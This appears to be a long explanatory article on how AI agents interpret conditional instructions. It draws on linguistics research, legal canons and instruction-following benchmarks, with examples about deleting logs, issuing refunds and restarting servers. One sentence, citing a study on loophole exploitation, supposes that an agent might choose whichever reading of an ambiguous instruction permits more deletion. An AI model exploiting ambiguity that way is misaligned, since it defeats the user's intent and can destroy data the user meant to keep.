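Nearly everyone accepted both sentences when no blue marble had a dot, which is what the two-way reading requires. When every marble had a dot, most people still accepted "if not" but few accepted "unless". When only some blue marbles had a dot, people accepted "unless" consistently less often than "if not", but much more often than plainly false sentences, which they accepted only 2.4% of the time. So "unless" suggests the two-way reading but doesn't strictly mean it.

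In *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter explain the bottom row by a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted in using a word. "Unless it is blue" presupposes that being blue makes a difference, so at least some blue marbles must lack dots. Hearers can also perfect "unless" just as they perfect "if", and Nadathur and Lassiter attribute the stronger lean to the combination of the two. A speaker can still cancel the two-way reading, for example by saying "The answer is no unless you ask" and adding that it might be no even then.

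This tendency was weaker in negative sentences. When only some of the blue marbles had dots, people accepted "No marble has a dot unless it is blue" and the "if not" version at similar rates, between 73% and 81%. Similarly, "don't delete any log unless I approve it" probably allows an agent to keep an approved log, for instance because a legal hold arrived after the approval.

These were statements about marbles, and orders may work differently. But the results suggest that the word "unless" alone doesn't firmly forbid deleting held logs in the administrator's instruction to "delete the log files older than 90 days unless they are on legal hold". The ban is firm because people know that a legal hold is meant to preserve records.

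### Biscuit conditionals

In some conditionals, the consequent holds whether or not the antecedent does. A person who says "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" means that there is pizza in the oven, and the if-clause only tells the hearer when this might be useful. Linguists call these biscuit conditionals, after the philosopher J. L. Austin's example about biscuits on a sideboard. Hearers recognize them by seeing that the two parts are independent, since hunger doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven.

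Users say such things to agents too. "If you need my approval, I'm on a flight until six" means that the user is unreachable until six, whether or not the agent needs approval. An agent that read "if" as "only if" would conclude that the user was reachable as long as it didn't need approval. An agent that read the sentence as a strict conditional would learn nothing about whether the user was reachable until it needed approval, and by then it might have planned its work badly.

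### How 25 models read the two kinds of conditional

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The model tests ran in October and November 2025, so they include no models released in 2026.

Each item gave a short context and a conditional spoken by someone such as Mary, then asked about the consequent. In the control items, the antecedent was true and the context also settled whether the consequent was true. In the critical items, the antecedent was false and the context left the consequent open. In one critical item, nobody had mowed the lawn and the flowers still needed watering. Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and the question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. The researchers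 counted "no" as correct. In a matching biscuit item, John was not hungry, there was pasta in the fridge, and Mary said, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". The question was whether there was pizza, and the correct answer was "yes".

People gave the expected answer to more than 88% of the ordinary critical items, but only 57% of the biscuit items. The models did about as well as people on the control items but much worse on the critical ones. Most models followed one of two patterns.

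| Pattern on the critical items | Models |
|---|---|
| Strict logic for both kinds of conditional | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-oss 120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1, Qwen3-VL 235B, GLM-4.6, Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro, Virtuoso Large |
| "If and only if" for both kinds | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Kimi K2, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4o-mini, OLMo 2 32B, Mistral 7B, Nemotron Nano 9B |
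| Varying answers to ordinary conditionals, rarely a biscuit reading | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus |
| Mostly "yes" to everything | Falcon 7B |

The remaining model, the small DistilBERT, got nothing right. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97.2% of the ordinary critical items and 16.7% of the biscuit ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.1% and 2.8%. Falcon 7B was the only model that did clearly better on biscuit items (47.2%, against 5.6% on ordinary ones), probably because "yes" was the expected answer there. Average accuracy over all items barely varied by language, from 63.9% in English to 65.2% in Catalan. Whether a model was open or closed, or had been trained for reasoning, also made no difference.

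The answer scored as correct on the lawn item doesn't follow from what Mary said. Paul might have earned 50€ in some other way, such as by cooking dinner. The strictly right answer is that Mary's statement doesn't settle the matter, but this never counted as correct. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but the models' answers only into true and false. A model that always applied strict logic would thus score zero on the critical items, while one that read every "if" as "if and only if" would score 50%.

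The figure for people may also be too high. Someone who answers "no" to "is it true that Paul got 50€?" may mean that Paul didn't get the money, or only that we can't conclude he did. When Evcen and colleagues offered "can't tell" as an explicit choice, the share of perfected answers ranged from 21% to 92% across their experiments, depending largely on the question and on what the speaker knew. People's answers to the biscuit conditionals are also a weak standard, since they gave the expected answer only slightly more than half the time.

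Most models applied one reading to everything, and this finding doesn't depend on which answers count as correct. People usually said "no" about Paul's money and more often than not "yes" about the pizza, while 20 of the 25 models treated the two kinds of sentence alike. Morosi and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward literal meaning, which they trace to learning language without real-world context. That explanation fits the 12 strict models but not the eight that always read "if" as "only if", because those eight departed from the literal meaning even where people don't.

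### What this means for an agent that gives refunds

Suppose a shop owner tells a customer-service agent, "Refund the order if it arrived damaged". A customer whose order arrived intact but three weeks late asks for a refund. On the strict reading, the instruction doesn't apply to this order, but on the perfected reading, which treats "if" as "only if", the owner has forbidden the refund.

If the agent has no other instructions, it shouldn't refund a late order on either reading, because it needs some authority to spend the shop's money. But the reading might change what it tells the customer. An agent that reads the instruction strictly can say that it isn't authorized to refund late orders and will ask the owner. One that hears "if" as "only if" might say that the shop refunds only damaged orders, which may be false.

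The difference matters more when another rule applies. If the shop promises on its website to refund orders more than two weeks late, an agent that reads both rules strictly can follow both. An agent that reads the owner's "if" as "only if" faces a contradiction, and may refuse a refund that the shop owes.

The right reading depends partly on what question the owner was answering. If the agent had asked "Which orders should I refund?", the owner's reply would sound like a complete list. If it had asked what to do about damaged orders, it could not infer anything about late ones from the reply. An agent often sees only a written rule, without the question that prompted it. Its rules may also come from several people, none of whom knows all the others' rules. Each of them is like Mary without the orange button, so the agent should be cautious about treating one person's rule as complete.

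Duties, permissions and prohibitions also behave differently when an agent perfects them.

| Instruction | What the perfected reading adds |
|---|---|
| Duty: "Refund the order if it arrived damaged." | Don't refund it if it arrived intact. |
| Permission: "You may refund the order if it arrived damaged." | You may not refund it if it arrived intact. |
| Prohibition: "Don't refund the order if the customer has opened it." | Refund it, or at least feel free to, if the customer hasn't opened it. |

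Cariani and Rips suspect that people are especially inclined to hear "if" as "only if" in permissions, though they didn't test this. They discuss an example from the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, a rule that lets people use a seat if they are disabled or older than 70. Everyone else would understand that they should sit elsewhere. The agent also has a reason to read the refund permission as a limit, because the permission would be pointless if the agent could already refund anything it liked. But the agent should still honor a permission that it has from another source.

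Reading "if" as "only if" makes the agent more restrained in the other two cases, but it is riskier with prohibitions because the agent infers a permission that nobody granted. An agent that reads "don't refund the order if the customer has opened it" this way might refund any unopened order, including one from two years ago. The safer reading is that an unopened package removes one objection to a refund, but the agent still needs a reason to give one.

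Sometimes an agent has to read "if" as "only if" to be useful. The administrator who says "ask me if you can't tell" doesn't want questions about files whose status is clear, although the strict reading allows the agent to ask about all 400 logs. But the agent shouldn't treat the instruction as a ban on every other question. If it finds that someone removed 50 legal holds from the register overnight, it can tell that those files are no longer on hold, but it should still ask before deleting them.

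The owner can avoid the problem by saying whether the list is complete, as Mary did with "Here are ALL of them". For the shop, the owner could write "damage is the only ground for a refund" or "for other complaints, follow the returns policy".

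## Which part of an instruction a condition covers

An agent can understand "if" and still apply a condition to the wrong part of an instruction. The wording often allows two readings of what the condition covers that lead to the same action in most situations, so neither the user nor the agent may notice the ambiguity until the readings lead to different actions.

### One condition after two actions

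In "Back up the folder and delete the old copies if the disk is full", the condition may cover both actions (the wide reading) or only the deletion (the narrow reading). If the disk is full, the agent should do both under either reading. If the disk has space, the agent should do nothing under the wide reading and only make the backup under the narrow one.

Most people would probably choose the narrow reading, since a full disk is a reason to delete things but hardly a reason to make another copy. "Lock the door and set the alarm if you're the last to leave" has the same structure but clearly needs the wide reading, so grammar alone can't determine which reading is right.

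Lawyers have two competing rules for such cases. The rule of the last antecedent, which *The Doctrine of the Last Antecedent, the Example in Barnhart* quotes from a standard treatise, applies qualifying words only to the nearest item they can sensibly modify. ("Antecedent" here means the words being modified, not the condition after "if".) The series-qualifier canon normally applies qualifying words to every noun or verb in a parallel list. *Legal Ambiguities* (2025) gives the example "Only cars and trucks with permits are allowed", where the choice of rule decides whether cars need permits.

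Whether a qualifier covers one item in a list or all of them can affect a prison sentence. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court interpreted a law that set a longer minimum sentence for people with certain earlier convictions. The list of those convictions ends with "sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward" (LawProse, *Last-Antecedent Canon vs. Series-Qualifier Canon*). The majority applied "involving a minor or ward" only to the last item, so an earlier conviction for sexually abusing an adult counted. Justice Elena Kagan dissented and applied the phrase to the whole list, partly because the nouns in the list were parallel (Randall and Solan, 2023).

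*Statutory Interpretation From the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) tested how ordinary readers interpret such lists. The researchers showed people in the United States a rule such as "In parking area A, people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends" and asked whether the weekend limit covered all three vehicles or only trucks. Across four versions, an estimated 73% to 77% applied it to all three. Changing "trucks" to "food trucks" made no significant difference, and neither did adding a comma before "on weekends", although lawyers treat one as a sign that the modifier covers the whole list. But when the researchers replaced the main words with nonsense words, the answers split almost evenly. Readers probably relied more on what they knew about parking than on a rule of grammar.

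Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, asked 4,533 laypeople and 2,373 lawyers how they read the wording at issue in 180 real legal disputes. On average, about three-quarters of the laypeople agreed on one reading. In the disputes where the court had relied on the last-antecedent rule, which attaches a modifier to the nearest phrase before it, only 43.3% of lay answers matched the court's. The rule is therefore a poor default for an agent that takes instructions from people who aren't lawyers.

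The series-qualifier canon isn't a safe default either. The parking rule lists three similar things, while "back up" and "delete" are quite different actions. Even in the parking experiment, about a quarter of readers chose the narrow reading. Chen (2025) argues that how most people use language cannot settle which of two rival rules is right. In practice, an agent also works for one user, who may be in the minority.

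The agent can often find an action that is acceptable on both readings. If the disk has space, neither reading requires deleting anything, and an unwanted backup does little harm. The agent can then make the backup, leave the old copies alone and tell the user what it did.

### One condition for many files

The condition in "If the files are old, delete them" can apply to each file or to the whole set. Suppose three of the ten files in a folder are old. An agent that checks each file separately deletes those three, while one that applies the condition to the whole set deletes nothing, because not all ten are old. The worst mistake would be to mix the two readings and delete all ten files after finding one old one.

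For ordinary logs, the file-by-file reading is almost certainly right. But suppose the ten files are parts of one archive that can't be opened unless every part is present. Deleting three would make the other seven unusable, so the user probably meant the condition to apply to the archive as a whole. An agent therefore has to know how the files are related as well as how old they are.

Some conditions make sense only for a set. A single page can't be in the wrong order, so "if the pages are in the wrong order, print them again" has to be about the whole document. Conditions about size are harder to interpret. "If the files are over 10 gigabytes, compress them" could refer to each file or to their total size. Given twenty files of one gigabyte each, the agent would compress none of them if the limit applies to each file, but all of them if it applies to the total.

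The agent also has to decide which files "the files" refers to. Tobia and colleagues asked people what "any administrative assistant" meant in a company's rule, and most took it to mean all the assistants in that company, although the rule didn't state that limit. People rely on context in the same way when they say "the files" to mean those in the folder they have just been discussing. An agent that searched the whole disk for old files would be applying the right condition, but to files the user didn't mean.

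### Negation and "only"

"Don't restart the server if users are logged in" and "Restart the server only if no one is logged in" both forbid a restart while anyone is logged in, but they differ when the server is empty. Someone who gives the second instruction probably wants a restart, so the agent should wait for the last user to leave and then restart the server. The first instruction only limits restarts that the agent has some other reason to make.

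This difference comes from what the speaker seems to want. As the first section explained, "only if", taken literally, forbids a restart while someone is logged in but doesn't order one once everyone has logged out. A user who wants the restart can make that clear by writing "restart the server as soon as no one is logged in", or by using "unless".

"Don't" can also make an instruction ambiguous. A user who says "Don't restart the server if a page loads slowly" could mean that a slow page makes a restart forbidden, perhaps because slowness is a sign that a long calculation is running. More likely, they mean that a slow page isn't a good enough reason to restart. Suppose a page is slow and the server has also stopped saving customers' orders. On the first interpretation, the agent must leave the server running, but on the second, it may restart the server because of the lost orders. The sentence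 about logged-in users has the same structure, but the second interpretation doesn't come to mind because nobody would think of a login as a reason to restart a server.

The scope of a ban can also be unclear. Tobia and colleagues gave people a restaurant chain's rule that no one may enter with dogs or cats, then described a customer with a pet rabbit. Just 36% said the rule banned only dogs and cats, compared with 52% when the rule was a law instead. If users think about their own rules as people thought about the restaurant's, an agent told not to restart a server shouldn't shut it down and start it again an hour later.

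### Once, every time, and already

"If it rains, close the window" could apply only to this afternoon or to every shower from now on. The condition could also mean the moment rain starts or any time rain is falling. If it is already raining when the user speaks, an agent that waits for rain to start will leave the window open until the next shower, while an agent that responds to falling rain will close it at once. If the user reopens the window during a shower, the first agent will leave it open and the second will close it again, which may annoy the user.

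People who program home devices with trigger-action rules ("if this happens, do that") face the same problem. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes events, which happen at a moment, from states, which last for a while. In its studies, people interpreted the same rules differently and made mistakes when they wrote rules to produce a given behavior. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) describes ten kinds of error in such rules, some of which involve timing. In a study of 153 people, most kinds of error made it harder to predict what a rule would do.

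A user might tell an agent "message me if the website is down", and the agent might check the site every minute. If the agent responds to the state of the site being down, it will send 60 messages during an hour's outage. If it responds only to the event of the site going down, it will send nothing if the site was already down when it started. The user almost certainly wants one message per outage, including the current one, which neither rule provides.

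Designers of formal languages can settle such questions by definition. *Conditional Timed Partial Orders* (Escobar and Lahijanian, 2026) describes a language for giving tasks to robots. In the paper's example, a hospital robot that passes near the cardiac wing must also collect a heart test report and deliver it to a cardiologist. The condition counts as true if the robot is near the wing at any point on its route, and the robot makes the delivery once, however often it passes.

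But a precise definition may still not match what the user wants. The planning software looks for the quickest route that satisfies the instructions, and a route that avoids the wing requires no delivery, so the robot would stay away from the wing whenever that saved time. If the hospital needs the report, it should order the delivery without a condition.

### What language models do with scope

Linguists who test models on scope have mostly used statements with words such as "every" and "a". The instruction "Copy every folder to a drive" has a similar ambiguity, since it could mean one drive for all the folders or a separate drive for each. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024), Gaurav Kamath and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on almost 1,000 ambiguous sentences. Some models chose people's preferred reading more than 90% of the time.

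A model can pick the more common reading without detecting that another one exists. *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (2023) tested models on translating ambiguous sentences into a formal language. A model that could produce one interpretation of a sentence usually did not produce the other at all. But when three people interpreted each of 80 examples, all three agreed on only 42. The models tested are now several generations old.

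Newer models seem better at predicting how people will read a text. Martínez gave GPT-4.1 and o3, both from 2025, the same legal disputes and found that they predicted the majority reading about as well as the judges had. The models estimated the split among readers much more accurately when he asked for a probability than when he repeatedly asked for a yes or no. An agent might therefore do better to estimate how many people would choose each reading before committing to one.

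*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that models can notice that an instruction is ambiguous and exploit the ambiguity. An agent with a strong reason to free disk space might choose whichever reading allows more deletion.

Models also make scope errors when the wording is clear. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on 600 prompts in which some requirements apply only to part of the answer. One prompt asks for a college recommendation as a JSON object in which one field must contain the heading "Pros and Cons", with the text under that heading in capitals. A model that capitalizes the whole answer has applied the requirement too broadly. The prompts are divided equally among four depths, from requirements on the whole answer (depth 0) to requirements on a part within a part within a part (depth 3). A program checks each requirement against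 the part it covers.

The table shows the results for the two best models. "All met" is the share of prompts on which the model met every requirement, and "each met" is the share of individual requirements that it met.

| Depth | GPT-5.5, all met | GPT-5.5, each met | Claude Opus 4.6, all met | Claude Opus 4.6, each met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 49.3% | 59.8% | 42.0% | 60.3% |
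| 2 | 43.3% | 59.7% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 66.9% | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The other five models met every requirement on at most 6% of the prompts at depth 3.

The largest drop comes with the first level of nesting. After that, the two best models meet individual requirements at a fairly steady rate, so the continuing fall in the "all met" columns probably comes more from the number of requirements than from depth. Mao and Chen's sample prompt at depth 0 has one requirement, and the one at depth 3 has about six. The scoring may also exaggerate the first drop, because every requirement in a section counts as failed if the model leaves the section out or formats it so that the program can't find it.

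The percentages show that a model can fail to apply a requirement to the right part even when the prompt explicitly identifies that part. They don't measure how often an agent would delete the wrong file, because these prompts are about the format of an answer and contain no conditional actions. Nested requirements are common in practice. Mao and Chen examined 606 prompts from software projects that specified an output format, and 67.8% of them had at least one level of nesting.

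### When to reword and when to ask

A user who knows what they want can remove all four ambiguities by rewording the instruction.

| Ambiguous instruction | Clear wording for one meaning | Clear wording for another |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the folder and delete the old copies if the disk is full. | If the disk is full, do both of these: back up the folder and delete the old copies. | Back up the folder now. If the disk is full, also delete the old copies. |
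| If the files are old, delete them. | Delete each file that is over 90 days old. | If every file is over 90 days old, delete them all. Otherwise, delete none. |
| Don't restart the server if a page loads slowly. | While any page is loading slowly, do not restart the server. | A slow page alone is not a reason to restart the server. |
| If it rains, close the window. | If it is raining now or starts raining today, close the window once. | From now on, close the window whenever it is open and rain is falling. |

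An agent can't solve the problem by itself by rewriting the instruction more precisely, because that requires choosing a reading. It should first check whether the choice matters. If the disk is full, or all ten files are old, both readings lead to the same action and asking would waste the user's time. If they lead to different actions, the agent can look for evidence of what the user meant, such as a backup schedule or a note that the files form one archive.

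If the evidence doesn't settle which reading is right and no action is safe on both, only the user can settle it. Sometimes the user hasn't decided either. For example, someone who says "if it rains, close the window" on a cloudy morning may not have thought about next week, in which case no context would tell the agent whether the rule still applies then.

The agent shouldn't expect users to point out the ambiguity. Martínez's lay participants were on average 86.5% certain of their own readings, although about a quarter disagreed with the majority in a typical dispute. Even in disputes with a clear majority, they correctly judged whether most other laypeople shared their reading only 66.7% of the time. A user who sees only one meaning may be puzzled by a question about what "if" covers, so it is better to ask about the case at hand: "The disk still has space. Should I make the backup anyway?"

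## Choosing the right branch when the facts are in the prompt

After an agent works out what a condition covers, it has to decide whether the condition holds. This is easiest when the prompt already contains the facts. Suppose the administrator pastes in a table showing each log file's age and whether it is on legal hold. The agent doesn't need to open a register or ask anyone, so if it deletes a held file, the mistake comes from how it handled the prompt.

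### Judging what follows from a conditional

Researchers have often tested models by asking what follows from a conditional, without giving them an instruction to follow. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about short arguments. One question was whether "If Alex finished the race, then Chris finished the race" and "Chris did not finish the race" together imply that Alex did not finish. Other versions used invented words, such as "flugel" and "zargled", so that general knowledge couldn't help. On the arguments that logicians agree about, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5% of the time and GPT-4o 79.7%. The weakest models did no better than guessing.

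In one of the fallacies, the premises were "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding" and "Mary was not at the wedding", and the conclusion was that Sue was not there either. A model that interprets "if" as "only if" would accept this argument, and eight of the 25 models in Morosi and colleagues' study interpreted it that way.

The models' answers mostly matched people's judgment that a conditional can fail when something is added to its condition. For example, "If the match is struck, it will light" doesn't imply that a soaked match will light when struck. The material reading of "if" allows that inference, so the models were not using that reading. This result matches Fine's account of commands, which blocks the same inference.

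Models had more trouble with conditionals inside other conditionals. Suppose only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can win a tournament. Then it is certain that if the Warriors lose, then if the Lakers lose too, the Celtics win. The Lakers are far ahead, so the Warriors will probably lose. It doesn't follow that the Celtics will probably win if the Lakers lose, because the Celtics are a weak team and the Warriors would be more likely to win. The models that did best on the other arguments all accepted this inference when they answered immediately. They did better when they reasoned step by step, but most still accepted it surprisingly often.

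Two studies from 2026 examine how models interpret conditionals, rather than whether they can spot a valid argument. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) asked four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to rate how acceptable conditionals sound. People dislike "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working", even if the TV almost certainly works, because the socks are irrelevant. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's ratings averaged about 69 for conditionals whose first part supports the second, and about 25 for those with unrelated parts. Without examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B averaged about 66 on the supported conditionals, close to the human rating, while the other three models averaged 51 to 56. Llama 3.1 70B relied almost entirely on probability. A model like that might not detect when an instruction's condition is irrelevant to its action, which can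 be a sign that the user made a mistake.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what conditionals presuppose. "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" suggests that John has a sister whether or not he flies. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may suggest only that he has a wetsuit if he is a diver. An agent told "if the customer is a member, send them their voucher" faces a similar question about whether non-members have vouchers.

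In the study, 120 people and four models rated how likely such things were for 90 sentences. People gave lower ratings when the condition was irrelevant, but GPT-5 gave the wetsuit 6 out of 7 both for a scuba diver and for someone who likes coffee. The small Qwen 2.5 7B matched people's ratings best, though only loosely, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.38. But when the prompt included background about the person, its explanations met 39% of the criteria on a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, compared with 63% for GPT-5. Another language model scored the explanations and agreed with human annotators about 79% of the time.

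### Conditions in real agents' prompts

A model that passes these tests may still not carry out a conditional order. In an inference test, the model answers a question about a conditional and a relevant fact that appear side by side. An agent has to notice that a rule somewhere in a long prompt applies, match it with a fact from somewhere else, and then act or hold back. A model can also fail an inference test and still follow a conditional order correctly. For example, one that reads every "if" as "only if" would be wrong about Mary and Sue but could still delete the right log files.

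*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested obedience more directly. It combined the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding agent Cursor, with user queries that GPT-4o had drafted and people had rewritten. The resulting 707 instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements. Some requirements were conditional, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". Programs, GPT-4o or both checked whether the models' answers met each requirement.

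All 15 models met a smaller share of the conditional requirements (24.3% to 41.5%) than of the plain ones (45.6% to 59.8%). The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Plain requirements met | Conditional requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
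| Crab-DPO-7B | 48.3% | 24.3% |

To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional requirements that four of the models had failed, removed the conditions and retested the models. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which they attributed to the models misjudging the condition. This share may be a little high, since rewording a requirement can also make it more noticeable. In the other cases the model failed even without the condition, so the conditional requirements were probably harder in other ways too. The gap in the table is therefore larger than the effect of the conditions themselves.

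These models are also several generations old. *LSRIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small Qwen3-8B later met 64.4% of all requirements on the same test, more than any of the original 15 models. Some of the increase may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, because Qi and colleagues had measured only 58.4% for Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. *LSRIF* doesn't give a separate figure for conditional requirements. In *Harness-IF*, the 2026 test of coding agents described earlier, models followed conditional rules slightly more often than plain ones. The tasks were different, but the result suggests that the large gap measured in 2025 isn't a permanent feature of language models.

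### Scoring only the branch that applies

Qi and colleagues scored a conditional requirement only when its condition was met. A model that put the keyword "paper" in every answer, however short, would lose no points. The scores therefore measure under-triggering but not over-triggering.

Ren and colleagues built a similar rule into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their training data contained 10,574 conditional structures. For each one, GPT-4.1 decided from the input which branch applied, and only that branch's requirements counted toward the score.

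Suppose the instruction is "If the article is about finance, add a risk warning. Otherwise, add a joke," and the article is about finance. The table compares Ren and colleagues' rule with the common method of averaging over all requirements.

| The model's answer contains | Average over both branches | Active branch only |
|---|---|---|
| A risk warning | 0.5 | 1 |
| A risk warning and a joke | 1 | 1 |
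| A joke | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives the highest score to a model that follows both branches, so it encourages over-triggering. Scoring only the active branch removes that incentive, but it doesn't penalize the unwanted joke. That would require a separate check that the model didn't follow the inactive branch.

When Ren and colleagues removed the branch rule from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, its IFEval score fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. IFEval tests simple requirements such as word counts and has no conditional ones, so the drop shows that the rule improved training in general but doesn't show whether it helped the model handle conditions.

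ComplexBench, which Wen and colleagues published in 2024, gives more direct evidence. Its 1,150 instructions combine requirements in four ways: all at once, as a chain of steps, as a selection between branches, or nested inside one another. On items that mix selection and chains nested three levels deep, Ren and colleagues' full method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7% to 69.1% and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 40.0% to 45.9%. At two levels, the gains were 4.6 and 1.6 points. The method also changed how the training scored sequences of steps, so these gains can't be attributed to the branch rule alone. Ren and colleagues trained no models larger than 14 billion parameters.

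### Following many branches in a row

The administrator's sentence has only a few branches, but a company's procedures can have dozens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LogicIF*, tested long chains of conditions by turning computer programs into English:

1. They started with programs that solve difficult programming-contest problems.
2. A language model replaced meaningful names with generic ones, made the logic more complicated and added counters, for example to record how often the program enters an "if" block.
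3. The model then described the program as an instruction in plain English and checked the description against the code.
4. The researchers ran the program on test inputs to get the correct results and counter values.

The tested models were given only the English instruction and an input. They had to work through the steps in writing, without using code. The final set has 426 instructions that average 662 words, and the underlying programs contain 2,253 conditional statements. Human reviewers judged that 97% of the instructions described their programs fully and correctly.

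GPT-5 followed 85.0% of the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 69.7%, GPT-4o 20.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.8%. GPT-5's score fell from 90.9% on the easiest third to 74.1% on the hardest. A model fails an instruction if it gets any of about seven inputs wrong, so GPT-5 may have handled as many as 98% of the individual inputs correctly.

The counters show whether a model took the right path to its answer. On the hardest instructions, GPT-4.1-mini gave the right results 71.2% of the time, but the right results and the right counters only 41.7% of the time. In some of the cases where the results were right but the counters were wrong, the model may have just miscounted. In others, it probably reached the right result through the wrong branch, like an agent that keeps a 30-day-old log because it wrongly believes the log is on hold. That mistake hasn't done any harm yet, but the same confusion could make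 the agent mishandle the next file.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help sort the errors. Models seldom skipped steps or did them in the wrong order. More often they took a wrong branch, repeated a loop the wrong number of times, misread the instruction or lost track of a value. Training on 27,324 instructions of this kind raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 16.7 points on a smaller version of the test.

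Rules written for people are usually less exact than these. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli et al., 2025) contains 55 sets of if-then rules, produced from recorded customer-service conversations and nested up to four levels deep. One set covers a customer who wants to return an item that doesn't fit. The agent must check the customer's membership level, then when they bought the item and whether they have the receipt or packaging. A bronze member can return it within 90 days, or later with a receipt.

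At each point in a conversation, six models had to choose the rule that applied and the next action. With nested rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right rule 82% of the time, but got both the rule and the action right only 39.3% of the time. The second figure probably understates the model's accuracy, because the correct action was defined as whatever the human agent had done next, and many of the 30 possible actions overlap. For example, when a customer gives an account number, the agent might verify the customer's identity or validate the purchase.

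Ghazarian and colleagues also wrote the rules in three ways. The nested version puts conditions under other conditions, as in an outline. The flat version repeats the full set of conditions in every rule, as in "if the customer is a bronze member and bought the item within 90 days, allow the return". The third version puts the flat rules into JSON, a structured data format. The table shows how often each model chose both the right rule and the right action.

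| Model | Nested | Flat | Flat, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 33.1% | 20.8% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 29.6% | 20.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.2% | 28.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.2% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

The best model did about equally well with all three formats, but flattening the rules sharply lowered the scores of both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the models could name two rules instead of one, however, the second version scored 39.4% with both nested and flat rules. Flattening seems to have made it harder to choose between similar rules, not harder to understand them. The format also made less than four points' difference when models wrote a reply themselves or judged whether a reply broke the rules. So there is little reason to rewrite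 a clear nested procedure as a flat list.

When the models wrote replies themselves, compliance varied widely. With nested rules, the three Claude models complied 93% to 95% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 90%, but Qwen3 14B complied only 23% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 14%, partly because some models didn't reply in the required format. The high scores may be too generous, because the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested and could easily have missed violations in the replies it approved. When Ghazarian and colleagues had tested whether it could tell compliant replies from violations, it was right only 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

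### Whether reasoning first helps

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which clearly helps with long chains of branches. On Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% without reasoning and 69.7% with it, and Qwen3-32B rose from 8.9% to 30.5%. Prompts to reason step by step also improved the accuracy of all 29 models in Holliday and colleagues' inference tests, by up to 21.5 points.

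Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found the opposite for ordinary instructions. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Newer models' scores fell less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 2.8 on ComplexBench, and DeepSeek-V3 lost less than a point on each.

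Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to see what had gone wrong. After reasoning, models often focused on the content of the answer and missed a simple requirement such as a word limit. They also added helpful extras that broke a rule, such as a comment after an answer meant to contain only a quotation. But reasoning helped them produce valid JSON and meet unusual demands, such as using the letter q six times. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes. After reasoning, models gave less attention to the words that stated the requirements.

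The two sets of results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' test is hard because the model has to work out where each step leads, and reasoning is good for that. IFEval's requirements are easy to understand but hard to meet all at once while writing. A conditional order involves both difficulties. Reasoning should help an agent work out whether a log meets the conditions for deletion, but it could also make the agent more likely to neglect the short instruction at the end, "ask me if you can't tell".

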